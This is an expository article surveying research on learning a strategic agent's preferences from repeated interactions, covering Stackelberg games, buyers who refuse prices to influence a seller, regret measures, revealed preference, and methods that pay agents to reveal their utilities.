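# Learning a strategic agent's preferences from its repeated responses

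## What is the problem, and why does it matter that the agent anticipates the learner?

Preference learning is the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In its repeated form, a learner makes a move, such as setting a price or recommending a song, observes how an agent responds, and uses the response to choose the next move. The learner cannot see the agent's preferences. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied the case in which the agent knows that the learner is learning. Such an agent has a reason to respond in whatever way brings it better moves later, so the learner can no longer assume that each response shows what the agent likes.

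An early version of the problem comes from regulation. If a regulator raises a firm's target after a good year, the firm has a reason to avoid good years. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) connects it to online shops that record what each customer buys and declines. A customer who knows about the records may turn down a good price in the hope of a better one. US regulators are now addressing the use of personal data in pricing. *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (Hong, 2026) reports on a proposal to warn companies that hiding this use could break consumer law.

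In security, the learner is a defender who assigns guards to targets and watches which targets an attacker picks. In recommendation, it is a platform. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song for fear that the service will play too many similar ones. AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on people's choices and ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all the benefit an existing training method could have delivered.

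### The model

Most of the theory uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris et al., 2022) describes the repeated version. In each round, the learner picks a move x, and the agent sees it and picks a response y. The learner then receives u(x, y) and the agent receives v(x, y). The agent's utility function, v, assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome. The learner knows u but not v.

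Often a single private fact, called the agent's type, determines the whole of v. A buyer's type is her value for the good, the most she would pay for it. An attacker's type is what he gains or loses at each target.

A best response is the response that gives the agent the most utility in the current round, given the learner's move. An approximate best response gives the agent at most a small amount, written ε, less utility than a best response. A myopic agent always gives a best response. A forward-looking agent also considers how its response will change later rounds, and it may accept less utility now to gain more later. The agent is manipulating the learner when it does this to change what the learner infers. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pool shark, a strong player who loses on purpose until the opponent agrees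 to play for money.

How far ahead the agent looks depends on its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Utility in the next round counts γ times as much as utility now, utility two rounds ahead counts γ² times as much, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), called the discounted horizon, which is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. At γ = 0.5 the horizon is 2 rounds, and at γ = 0.9 it is 10. Discounting can represent impatience, or doubt about whether there will be a next round, in which case γ is the probability that the agent will still be present for it.

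Finally, the model assumes the learner can commit to a strategy. Before the first round, the learner fixes and announces a rule for choosing each move based on the history of play, and the agent plans its responses around that rule.

### A buyer who refuses a good price

Suppose the learner is a seller and the agent is a buyer who values a good at 0.8. The seller offers one unit per round, at a price of 0.5 in the first round. It has announced that it will charge 0.7 in each of the next ten rounds if she accepts the first offer and 0.3 if she refuses. This rule seems reasonable, since someone who pays 0.5 can probably pay more. The table shows what this buyer and a buyer with a value of 0.4 would earn.

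| Buyer's value | Response to 0.5 | Earned now | Earned in each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | accept | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | refuse | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | accept | −0.1 | 0 (she declines 0.7) |
| 0.4 | refuse | 0 | 0.1 |

If the buyer with value 0.8 is myopic, she accepts, because 0.3 is more than nothing. If she looks ahead, she gives up 0.3 by refusing and gains an extra 0.4 in each of the ten later rounds. Write S for the discounted weight of those rounds, γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰. Refusing is better for her when 0.4 × S is more than 0.3, which means S must exceed 0.75. This holds for any γ above about 0.43. At that threshold the discounted horizon is only 1.75 rounds, counting the current round, so even a buyer who thinks only slightly past the next purchase will mislead the seller.

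The buyer with value 0.4 also refuses, and she does so honestly, because 0.5 is more than the good is worth to her. Both buyers then accept 0.3 ten times in a row. Their responses match in every round, and another thousand rounds at 0.3 would not distinguish them. This is a failure of identification, because under this pricing rule more than one utility function fits the responses, however many the seller collects.

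Suppose the seller starts out thinking the two values equally likely. A refusal proves that the value is 0.4 if all buyers are myopic, and leaves the odds even if all are forward-looking. If half of the buyers with value 0.8 are myopic, a refusal lowers the seller's estimate of the probability that the value is 0.8 from one half to one third. Myopic buyers therefore make a refusal more credible, which helps forward-looking buyers with value 0.8 pass for buyers with value 0.4. Patel and colleagues find this effect in a fuller model, where adding myopic buyers to a forward-looking population can lower the seller's revenue.

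Learning from the buyer's responses earns the seller more than a flat price if buyers are myopic, but much less if they are forward-looking. Over eleven rounds, without discounting, the seller earns 7.5 from a buyer who accepts the first offer and 3.0 from one who refuses it. With the two values equally likely, the seller earns an average of 5.25 if buyers are myopic and 3.0 if they are forward-looking. A seller who ignored all responses and charged a flat 0.4 would earn 4.4 in either case, assuming that a buyer accepts a price equal to her value.

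The damage comes from how sharply the price reacts. As long as both later prices stay below her value, the buyer with value 0.8 gains by refusing only if the gap between those prices, multiplied by S, exceeds the 0.3 she gives up. At γ = 0.9, the weight S is about 5.9, so she would respond honestly if the gap were up to 0.05, but the announced rule has a gap of 0.4. A seller can also delay the price change instead of shrinking it, which is the idea behind the slower learning rules researchers have proposed.

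### Measuring what the learner loses

A learning rule is commonly judged by its regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned from the best fixed move if the other side had behaved the same way. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, showed why this measure fails against a strategic buyer. Suppose the buyer with value 0.8 always refuses to pay more than 0.3. Against that behaviour, the best fixed price was 0.3, which would have earned 3.3 over eleven rounds. The seller earned 3.0, so its regret is 0.3 and it appears to have done very well. Amin and colleagues add that the lower a rule's ordinary regret, the faster this kind of buyer can mislead it.

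Stackelberg regret changes the comparison. It is the learner's total shortfall compared with playing the best fixed move against an agent that always best-responds. For a game that stays the same over T rounds,

Stackelberg regret = T × maxₓ u(x, br(x)) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),

where br(x) is the agent's best response to x, with ties going the learner's way, and the sum is what the learner really earned (its expected value, if either side randomises). The best fixed price for a buyer with value 0.8 is 0.8, worth 8.8 over eleven rounds. Against a myopic buyer the seller's Stackelberg regret is therefore 1.3, and against the one who refuses it is 5.8. The second number records the loss that ordinary regret misses.

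### Predicting the agent, knowing it, and doing well

A learner may want to predict the agent's responses, to know the agent's utility function, or to do well for itself. These aims are easy to confuse, but the example shows that a learner can achieve the first without the other two. After the first round, the seller can predict that its buyer will accept 0.3, and it will be right every time. But it still can't tell whether her value is 0.8 or 0.4, and if her value is 0.8, it is collecting about a third of what it could.

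The learner's predictions can also be relied on only if it keeps its rule. The seller's records show a buyer who turns down a price of 0.5. But if the seller drops its rule and always charges 0.5, the buyer with value 0.8 no longer gains anything by refusing, so she accepts every time. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, showed that platforms with strategic users face this problem in general, because data gathered under one algorithm do not reflect how the same users would behave under another. They also constructed cases in which giving the platform a richer set of user models to choose from lowers its payoff, though it normally helps.

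A learner can do well without knowing the utility function, at least when the agent is myopic. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, consider a retailer that sees only what a customer buys and the resulting profit. In their simplest case, the customer gets utility √x from x units, and each unit costs the retailer 1. At a price p she buys 1/(4p²) units, which leaves a profit of 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), and this is highest at p = 2. The retailer can find that price from purchases and profits alone, without learning that the customer's utility is √x. Roth and colleagues prove that the approach extends to many goods, under some conditions on the shape of the utility function.

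Learning the utility function is the most demanding aim, and choices alone can never fully determine it, because doubling every number in v or adding the same constant to each leaves the agent's best responses unchanged. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to recover utilities only up to these changes. It studies a platform that recommends actions to several agents and sees whether they comply. If the agents give best responses, the platform cannot recover even this much. It can still learn to make recommendations that the agents have little reason to ignore, with total regret that grows only logarithmically in the number of rounds.

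### What the results assume about the agent and the learner

Published results on this problem can look contradictory. One theorem may guarantee a learner nearly everything and another nearly nothing, usually because their assumptions differ.

Patience is the most visible of these. In the example, it determines whether the buyer lies at all. Most models represent patience with γ, but in the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, users care about where the platform ends up in the long run and not about when it gets there. These users lose nothing by waiting, so a learner cannot get honest responses by reacting late.

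Apart from planning, agents differ in how accurately they play the current round. In a quantal (or Boltzmann) response, the agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × utility), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 5, a myopic buyer with value 0.8 accepts a price of 0.5 about 82% of the time, and one with value 0.4 accepts it about 38% of the time. These mistakes help a learner because their frequency depends on how strongly the agent prefers one option to the other, which can't be seen from a strict best response.

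Another model is the no-regret agent, whose average shortfall against its best fixed action tends to zero over time. This model suits people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner watching such an agent can come to match its best action just by copying its previous action. No method can guarantee recovering the agent's full utility function from the same observations.

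The agent's knowledge of the learning rule matters as much as its patience, since a buyer who does not know how the price will respond to her choices has no reason to refuse. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the agent knows both the learner's utility function and its algorithm. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) instead assumes that each side knows only its own utilities. The agent acts on its belief about the rule, which can be wrong. A buyer who wrongly suspects tracking may refuse a flat price of 0.5. She then misses out on a gain of 0.3, and the seller loses a sale.

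A learner can benefit from committing in advance to limit how it uses what it learns, because an agent that expects the learner to use its answers fully has more reason to hide its preferences. Suppose the seller in the example cannot commit to charging 0.7 after an acceptance. Once the buyer accepts, the seller knows that her value is 0.8 and will charge 0.8. A buyer who anticipates this expects no further gain if she accepts, so refusing becomes worthwhile once γ reaches about 0.38, even if the price after a refusal stays at 0.3. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier models in which sellers cannot commit and all buyers are forward-looking mostly predict much less revenue than a fixed price would earn.

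All of this assumes that the agent and the learner want different things. In a sale they do, because a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, note that an agent whose interests fully match the learner's has no incentive to manipulate it. Music recommendation falls between these cases, because the listener and the service both want good songs to come up but may disagree about how often.

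*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that receives the same reward as a person but doesn't know at first what that reward depends on. Even though their interests fully agree, the person anticipates the learner and may depart from the immediate best response, accepting a lower reward on one action so that the robot learns more from it.

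## What can be learned from an agent that does not plan around the learner?

Many agents respond without thinking about what the learner will do next. A shopper may not know that a shop keeps records, and a simple bidding program may have no model of the auctioneer. Such an agent does not mislead the learner, and it does not teach the learner either, unlike the person in the robot study by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It therefore gives a benchmark for the harder cases, where the agent does plan around the learner. How close the learner gets to the agent's utility function still depends largely on the mistakes the agent makes.

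### Utility up to rescaling

Doubling an agent's utilities or adding a constant to them leaves its best responses unchanged, and the constant can even differ from one of the learner's moves to the next. For any positive number λ and any function t of the learner's move, an agent with utility function v gives the same best responses as one with

v′(x, y) = λ · v(x, y) + t(x).

When researchers call a utility function learnable, they mean learnable up to a change of this kind.

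Not knowing the factor λ rarely matters, but not knowing t(x) can matter a lot, because t(x) includes everything the agent feels about the learner's move itself. Suppose a streaming service sometimes shows a long advert before its menu. A viewer who picks a thriller whether or not she sees the advert reveals how she ranks the genres, but not how much she dislikes adverts. A forward-looking viewer might reveal that too, since she would change what she watches if that led to fewer adverts.

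Economists call this learning from revealed preference. *Learning from Revealed Preference* (Beigman and Vohra, 2006) studies when a learner can use a buyer's purchases at some prices to forecast her purchases at others. It shows that the class of all possible buyers is too varied to learn from a finite sample, though some narrower classes are learnable. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) gives fast algorithms for simple cases, such as a buyer whose utility is a weighted sum of the quantities she buys. The retailer's method from Roth, Ullman and Wu is also part of this research. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work on revealed preference is passive, meaning that the learner gets a fixed set of the agent's choices and can't ask for more. That set is often too small to determine what the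 agent wants.

### Why mistakes are informative

If the agent never makes a mistake, a learner may not see the choices it needs, even if it can ask for more. For example, the table gives the utilities of two walkers who check a rain forecast and then decide what to wear.

| Clothing | First walker, dry | First walker, rain | Second walker, dry | Second walker, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light clothes | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
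| Jacket | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waterproofs | 0 | 8 | −20 | 20 |

Both walkers wear light clothes when the chance of rain is below 37.5%, waterproofs when it is above 62.5%, and a jacket in between. Their best responses agree at every forecast, but their utilities are not rescalings of each other. Without the jacket, the first walker would switch from light clothes to waterproofs at a 50% chance of rain, and the second at about 58%. An observer cannot learn these switching points from the walkers' best responses, because both choose the jacket at those forecasts.

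This is why the platform in the study by Alanqary and colleagues cannot always recover utilities from best responses. They also describe geometrically every utility function that fits the same best responses. Each option is a point on a graph, with its utility in dry weather on one axis and its utility in rain on the other, and a line joins options that are neighbours in the ranking of forecasts. The platform can learn the slope of each line from best responses, but not its length. The second walker's line from jacket to waterproofs has the same slope as the first walker's but is five times as long.

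The gap closes if the agent sometimes chooses an action that is better than the recommended one but not the best available. In the version of quantal response that Alanqary and colleagues use, a platform recommends an action, and the agent either follows it or switches to one that is at least as good. Bigger improvements are more likely, but every improvement happens sometimes. Suppose an app recommends light clothes when the chance of rain is 55%. The first walker will occasionally wear waterproofs instead, and the second never will, so the app can learn which of the two each walker prefers, even though neither is the best choice. In the games that the paper studies, the actions of other agents take the place of the weather, and the platform can choose how likely each combination of those actions is.

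The proof that this is enough has two steps. First, the forecast at which the walker becomes willing to switch between two options fixes the utility difference between them, up to a positive factor. Second, going from light clothes to a jacket and then to waterproofs must change utility by as much as going straight from light clothes to waterproofs. Once all three switching points are known, only one set of relative factors satisfies this condition, which leaves a single λ for each agent. The proof holds only if every option is better than every other in at least some circumstances. If waterproofs were worse than a jacket in both rain and sunshine, no forecast would make the walker switch to them, and the app would learn that they were worse but not by how much.

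The learner can find each switching point by repeated halving. It tries a forecast in the middle of the range, sees whether the walker ever switches, and keeps the half that contains the switching point. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. For n agents with at most m actions each and M possible combinations of actions, Alanqary and colleagues need on the order of n·m·M·log(1/ε) different recommendation schemes to reach an error of ε. Because of the logarithm, extra precision takes few additional schemes, but M grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with three actions each already have 59,049 combinations.

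That count also leaves out how long the learner must watch under each scheme, since a rare switch looks at first like no switch. Alanqary and colleagues bound the number of observations per scheme by m·exp(βC)·ln(1/δ), where m is the number of actions, β measures how accurately the agent chooses, C is the largest utility difference and δ is the chance of error the learner will accept. With three actions, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 14 observations at β = 0, about 2,050 at β = 5 and about 300,000 at β = 10. The learner needs more time to learn about an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and sees only best responses from an agent that makes none.

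The result also depends on the agent making only an unusual kind of mistake, in which it may miss the best improvement but never moves to something worse than the recommendation. Under the ordinary quantal model, the agent takes every action now and then, so seeing the walker in waterproofs once would prove nothing. The learner would have to count how often the walker wears them. Alanqary and colleagues avoid using frequencies because their platform does not know β.

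### Agents that are still learning what they like

Both walkers know their own tastes. The no-regret agent in the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is still discovering them. If it takes action aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds satisfies

maxₐ Σₜ v(a) − Σₜ v(aₜ) ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. With f(T) = √T, for example, the agent may lose up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is 0.01 per round.

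If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a learner that copies such an agent's previous action has a total error of at most 1 + f(T). In the first round the learner has nothing to copy, so it guesses and loses at most 1. In every later round it loses exactly what the agent lost one round earlier, and those losses add up to at most f(T). If the agent faces several situations, the learner copies the agent's last action in the same situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

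Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning more than the agent's best action by considering an agent that chooses the same action in every round. One example is a viewer who watches a thriller every night. Under one possible utility function, thrillers, comedies and documentaries are each worth 1/3 to her. Under another, thrillers are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Her regret is zero under both, and the learner sees the same choices, so it cannot tell which function is hers. As points in space, the two functions are about 0.82 apart, so the distances from any guess to each of them add up to at least that much. For at least one of the functions, the learner's average error is therefore at least about 0.41 per round, however long it watches.

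Rescaling does not explain this failure. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for the three genres also fit the viewer's behaviour, and so do 1, 0 and 0.9. The two sets imply different choices if the service ran out of thrillers. A real viewer would probably try the other genres at first, and the learner might get some information from those early choices. But a no-regret agent doesn't have to explore, so a guarantee that covers every such agent can't rely on exploration.

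The paper's other model is an agent whose choices converge to a Boltzmann response, so the learner can estimate its utilities from how often it chooses each action. Let p(a) be the share of rounds in which the agent has chosen action a. The estimate of its utility is

v̂(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all actions).

The learner can't recover an overall constant, so the formula subtracts the average to centre the estimates on zero. The table shows the calculation for a viewer with β = 1.

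| Genre | Share of choices | Logarithm of share | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 0.7 | −0.36 | 1.07 |
| Comedies | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.19 |
| Documentaries | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.88 |

The learner has to know β to determine the scale of the utilities. If β were 2, the same shares would give estimates half as large, so without β the learner can again determine the utilities only up to a factor λ.

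The estimates are wrong because the shares vary by chance and because the agent's early choices reflect its own mistaken beliefs about what it likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound both sources of error. If the agent's own total error grows no faster than √T, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error tends to zero. The bound gets much worse when some action is rare, so, as with the walkers, it takes longer to learn how an accurate agent values its lesser options. With β = 10 and a utility difference of 1 between two options, the agent chooses the worse one about once in 22,000 rounds, and until it does so the formula gives no estimate.

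The estimates are also only as good as the Boltzmann model. A viewer who watches a documentary one night in ten because she enjoys variety gets the same score for documentaries as one who picks them just as often by mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the model fits human limitations poorly, because an agent would need to know its utilities exactly to make Boltzmann mistakes about them.

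### Paying the agent to reveal its comparisons

A learner that can pay the agent does not have to wait for it to make mistakes. Suppose a viewer who always watches thrillers values them at 0.9 and comedies at 0.5. She will still choose a thriller if the service pays her 0.3 to watch a comedy, but she will choose the comedy if it pays her 0.5. She switches at a payment of 0.4, which is the difference in utility that her unpaid choices did not reveal. Payments also fix the scale λ, because they add to utility one for one.

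Raising the payment until the agent switches actions works if the agent is myopic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain why it fails with a no-regret agent, which may take a long time to react to a new payment. The agent's regret can even be negative if, by switching actions at the right moments, it has done better than any fixed action would have. An agent whose regret is −K for every action can do anything for the next K rounds and still have no positive regret, so the learner learns nothing from those rounds.

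Their solution is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses actions to maximise its utility plus the payment, and the learner chooses payments to minimise the same total. Each payment must be between 0 and 2, and the payments must add up to the number of actions. For the viewer above, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The learner starts by offering a payment of 1 for each genre. With her average utility of 0.5 subtracted, the genres are worth 0.4, 0 and −0.4 to her, so with the payments they are worth 1.4, 1 and 0.6.
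2. After each round, the learner lowers the payment for whatever she watched and raises all three slightly to keep the total at 3. With a step of 0.03, a night of thrillers changes the payments to 0.98, 1.01 and 1.01.
3. The learner repeats this for T rounds and takes the average payment for each genre. Subtracting each average from 1 gives the estimated utilities.

The only equilibrium is at payments of 0.6, 1 and 1.4, where every genre is worth 1. At any other payments some genre is worth more than 1, the viewer can gain by watching it, and the learner responds by paying less for it. When both sides of a zero-sum game have no regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, so the average payments approach 0.6, 1 and 1.4 even if the viewer's choices keep changing. The learner does not need to know the viewer's utilities, because it adjusts the payments using only what she watched.

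For one agent with m actions and regret of at most C√T, Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. They also prove that no method can reach that error in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, because an agent may ignore small utility differences until its average regret falls below them.

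The information is expensive. As the procedure converges, the viewer spreads her choices evenly over the three genres and the learner pays about 1 per round, more than the 0.8 gap between her favourite and least favourite genres. A cleverer method could not avoid this expense, because the smallest total payment that suffices is within a constant factor of the smallest number of rounds needed.

With several agents, the learner also sends signals. It pays all but one of them enough to follow its instructions, learns the remaining agent's utilities while the others' actions are fixed, and repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. This requires each agent to have low regret separately under each signal. Otherwise, an agent could build up negative regret while the learner was studying another agent, and then behave arbitrarily when its own turn came.

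*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) relies more heavily on signals, which it calls contexts, and needs fewer rounds. The paper assumes that an agent starts learning afresh whenever it sees a new context, which makes a form of halving possible again. To find how much better thrillers are than comedies for the viewer above, the learner begins with a range from 0 to 1 and tests two payments for comedies, 0.25 and 0.75, each in its own context. If C = 1, each test lasts 256 rounds, and her regret in each is at most 16. At a payment of 0.75, every night without a comedy adds at least 0.35 to her regret, so she skips comedies at most 45 times. The learner sees her watch them on more than three quarters of nights and concludes, with a safety margin, that the difference is below 0.83. At 0.25, a comedy is still 0.15 worse for her than a thriller, but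 she could watch up to 106 comedies without exceeding the regret limit, so that test may be inconclusive. The two payments can't both be too close to the true difference, so at least one test is always conclusive, and the range shrinks by at least a sixth each time.

For one agent, this takes on the order of mC²/ε² rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to games with incomplete information, such as poker, where players act without seeing each other's cards. The learner sees only the hand the players played, not what they would have done in other branches. It therefore pays the other players to follow a prescribed plan and compensates the player under study if the others depart from it. This lets it learn how much each action is worth to that player, given that play has reached a particular decision.

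Rare situations are the main obstacle. If a decision comes up in one hand out of a hundred, the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many rounds as it would if the decision came up every time. The known lower limit on rounds rises only a hundredfold, so a faster method may exist. The learner also has to repeat the procedure for every complete plan the players could follow, and ten decision points with two actions each give 1,024 plans.

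The learner can then use what it has learned to steer the players towards its preferred equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that its average payment over T rounds falls to zero, but only at a rate of about T^(−1/8), so cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

### Learning through moves alone

Many learners can't pay an agent to find out what it values. A defender, for example, has to learn which targets an attacker values from how the attacker responds to different placements of the guards. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies what such a learner can achieve against a no-regret agent. Earlier researchers had shown that a learner that knows the agent's utility function can earn close to the Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to one fixed strategy against an agent that best-responds.

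The guarantee does not hold without that knowledge. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar construct two games that differ only in the agent's utility function. Whatever rule the learner uses, some no-regret agent makes it lose an amount proportional to T in one of the two games. The learner could do well in either game if it knew which one it was playing, so the difficulty is learning about the agent rather than steering it.

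Suppose the seller in the pricing example knows that the buyer's value is either 0.4 or 0.8, and expects to trade with her for a million rounds. It tests a price of 0.6 for 1,000 rounds and plans to charge 0.4 from then on if she refuses. A buyer with value 0.8 can refuse every time. This costs her 200 in total, or 0.0002 per round, which is well within what a no-regret agent may lose. The seller then earns 0.4 in each of the remaining 999,000 rounds instead of the 0.8 it could have earned.

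A longer test would expose her, but each test round costs the seller 0.4 if her value is in fact 0.4. If the seller spends a fixed share of all rounds on tests, its loss against the buyer with value 0.4 grows in proportion to T. If the share shrinks to zero as T grows, some buyer with value 0.8 can refuse every test and still satisfy the no-regret condition.

The seller's problem in this example is that it does not know how fast the buyer's regret shrinks. If it knew that her regret never exceeds √T, which is 1,000 here, it could test for about 32,000 rounds, or 3% of the total. A buyer with value 0.8 could refuse at most 5,000 of these offers, and a buyer with value 0.4 could accept at most 5,000, so the seller could tell them apart.

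Knowing how the agent updates its choices also helps in more general games. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two examples. In the first, the agent has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have done better in the last round. The learner can infer the agent's best response from the direction of each shift, and use binary search to find the point where that response switches. In the second, the agent follows mirror ascent, a standard method, with step sizes the learner knows. The learner can then infer the agent's utilities, up to rescaling, from the size of each shift. This works even if the agent adds random noise to hide them, because the noise averages out.

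Once the learner knows the agent's best responses, it should choose a move slightly short of its ideal one. At a price of 0.8, the buyer with value 0.8 loses nothing by refusing. At a price of 0.8 − d, each refusal costs her d, so she refuses at most f(T)/d times, while the seller gives up d on each sale. Choosing d to balance the seller's losses from refusals and from the lower price gives a total loss on the order of √(T·f(T)), or T^(3/4) if f(T) = √T. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that this rate is essentially the best possible.

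A learner that knows how the agent learns may still be unable to learn from it quickly. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* deals with agents that respond to the average of the learner's past moves. After 1,000 rounds of one move, the learner needs 1,000 rounds of another to bring the average halfway between them, and then 2,000 rounds of the first move to bring it halfway back. Each large swing doubles the length of the history. Brown and colleagues had proved that finding the learner's best strategy against such agents can take a number of rounds exponential in the size of the agent's action set. The newer method looks for a strategy that no small change would improve much, and it changes the average only a little at a time. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, and the paper includes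 a proof that the exponential dependence is unavoidable.

### Can a manipulating agent have no regret?

The buyer who refused 1,000 test offers was manipulating the seller, but she still met the definition of a no-regret agent. So did the buyer in the original pricing example, who refused only the first offer. At the prices she faced, accepting every offer would have earned her 0.3 more in total, which is a regret of 0.0003 per round over a thousand rounds. Regret is calculated with the learner's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for how accepting the first offer would have raised all the later prices.

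The no-regret assumption therefore limits how much utility an agent can give up to manipulate the learner, but it doesn't rule manipulation out. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar describe an agent that tries to hide its utilities while staying within a "regret budget" it sets itself. If the seller returned to a price of 0.5 in every tenth round forever, a buyer with value 0.8 who always refused would lose 0.03 per round on average. That average would never shrink, so she would no longer count as a no-regret agent.

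For the learner that pays, the guarantee from Zhang, Chen and colleagues covers every agent whose regret stays below C√T, including one that tries to mislead the learner. Such an agent can slow the learner down, since the number of rounds needed rises with C², but it can't make the estimates converge to the wrong answer.

Requiring low regret within each context is much stricter than requiring it overall. When the learner pays the viewer 0.75 to watch comedies for 256 rounds, she would have to skip comedies in at least 192 of them to make the learner believe that 0.75 is not enough, and she would lose about 67 by doing so. If the relationship lasts a million rounds, an overall limit of √T would allow this, because she could lose up to 1,000. Yorulmaz and Başar's assumption rules it out, because the limit within that context is 16.

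A forward-looking viewer has no reason to respect that limit. If the learner will later use her answers to decide how much to pay her, she gains by seeming to dislike comedies more than she does. The further tests would be harder on her because they are longer, but they end, while the higher payments last as long as the learner relies on its findings. The assumption is reasonable for a bidding program that runs a standard learning algorithm separately in each context, but much less so for a person who can see that every new context comes from the same learner.

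## Should the learner predict responses, simulate the agent or recover its utility?

A forward-looking agent responds to the learner's policy, the rule the learner uses to choose its moves, as well as to the current move. Once the learner has found something out, it will usually want to change its policy, so it needs to know how the agent will respond to the new one. It can fit a formula that predicts responses from past moves and responses, or build a simulated agent and test policies on it. It can also look for the utility function that best explains the responses and work out what an agent with that utility function would do next.

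| Approach | What the learner builds | What it must assume | What data it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A map from moves and history to responses | The map survives a change of policy | Many responses to moves like those it plans to make | The agent was responding to the old policy |
| Simulation | A model of the agent that it can run | The simulated agent reacts to a new policy as the real one would | Enough to set the simulated agent's behaviour, or access to the agent itself | The simulation only repeats old habits, or the agent recognises the test |
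| Utility recovery | A utility function and a model of how the agent plans | The planning model is right and the utility function carries over | Fewer responses, but from varied situations | The learner mistakes plans, errors or beliefs for preferences |

These labels are descriptions, not established names. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) sort AI researchers' methods into seven groups that don't match these labels. For example, they treat recovering a utility function as one way of reconstructing an agent's behaviour. They also note that early methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking a changing agent is harder.

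### Predicting responses from past responses

The simplest predictor counts past responses. If a buyer has refused a price of 0.5 nine times out of ten, it predicts a 90% chance that she will refuse that price next time. A neural network trained on long histories also predicts responses, but in more detail. Neither method needs a theory of what the agent wants, so a bad theory can't cause errors in its predictions.

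Predicting responses from their past frequencies can take a lot of data. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) compared ways of predicting seven simulated drivers, each of whom picks one of four routes home at rush hour. Together the drivers have more than 16,000 possible combinations of routes. A method based on the drivers' utilities was already close to its best after 16 observations, while counting how often each combination occurred took about 10,000 to overtake it. Counting eventually predicts better because it converges on the true frequencies whatever the drivers want.

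It wins only if the drivers keep behaving as they did, and a change of policy can change their behavior. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and they built this into their forecasting models as a trade-off that a government could use. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and half a point lower for every point of inflation above that. While people expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 4%. A government that assumes the relationship between inflation and unemployment is fixed might commit to 4% inflation every year. People then come to expect 4%, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The records were accurate, but they described how people responded to a policy that the government has now dropped.

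*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the argument for models that a computer learns from data. Write the agent's response as

y = g(x, h; θ, ψ),

where x is the learner's move, h is the history, θ stands for the agent's preferences and abilities, and ψ is the learner's policy. A predictor trained under one policy learns g for that ψ only. If θ stays put when ψ changes, a learner that knows θ can calculate the new responses. With a forward-looking agent, it has to solve the agent's whole planning problem again, because each response depends on what the agent expects from the policy in every later round. According to the paper, a predictor trained only on data from the old policy cannot recover the new decision rule. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's warning about platforms that change their algorithms is the same point applied to recommendation.

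A learner that prefers prediction can train on changes as well as on levels. In training its simulated households, *Economic World Model* (2026) compares their choices with those of real households, and also compares how much each group's choices shifted between two dates. A seller that had tried several pricing rules could also make the rule an input to the map. This helps when the records contain changes like the one the learner is planning, but a learner considering a policy that nobody has tried has no such records.

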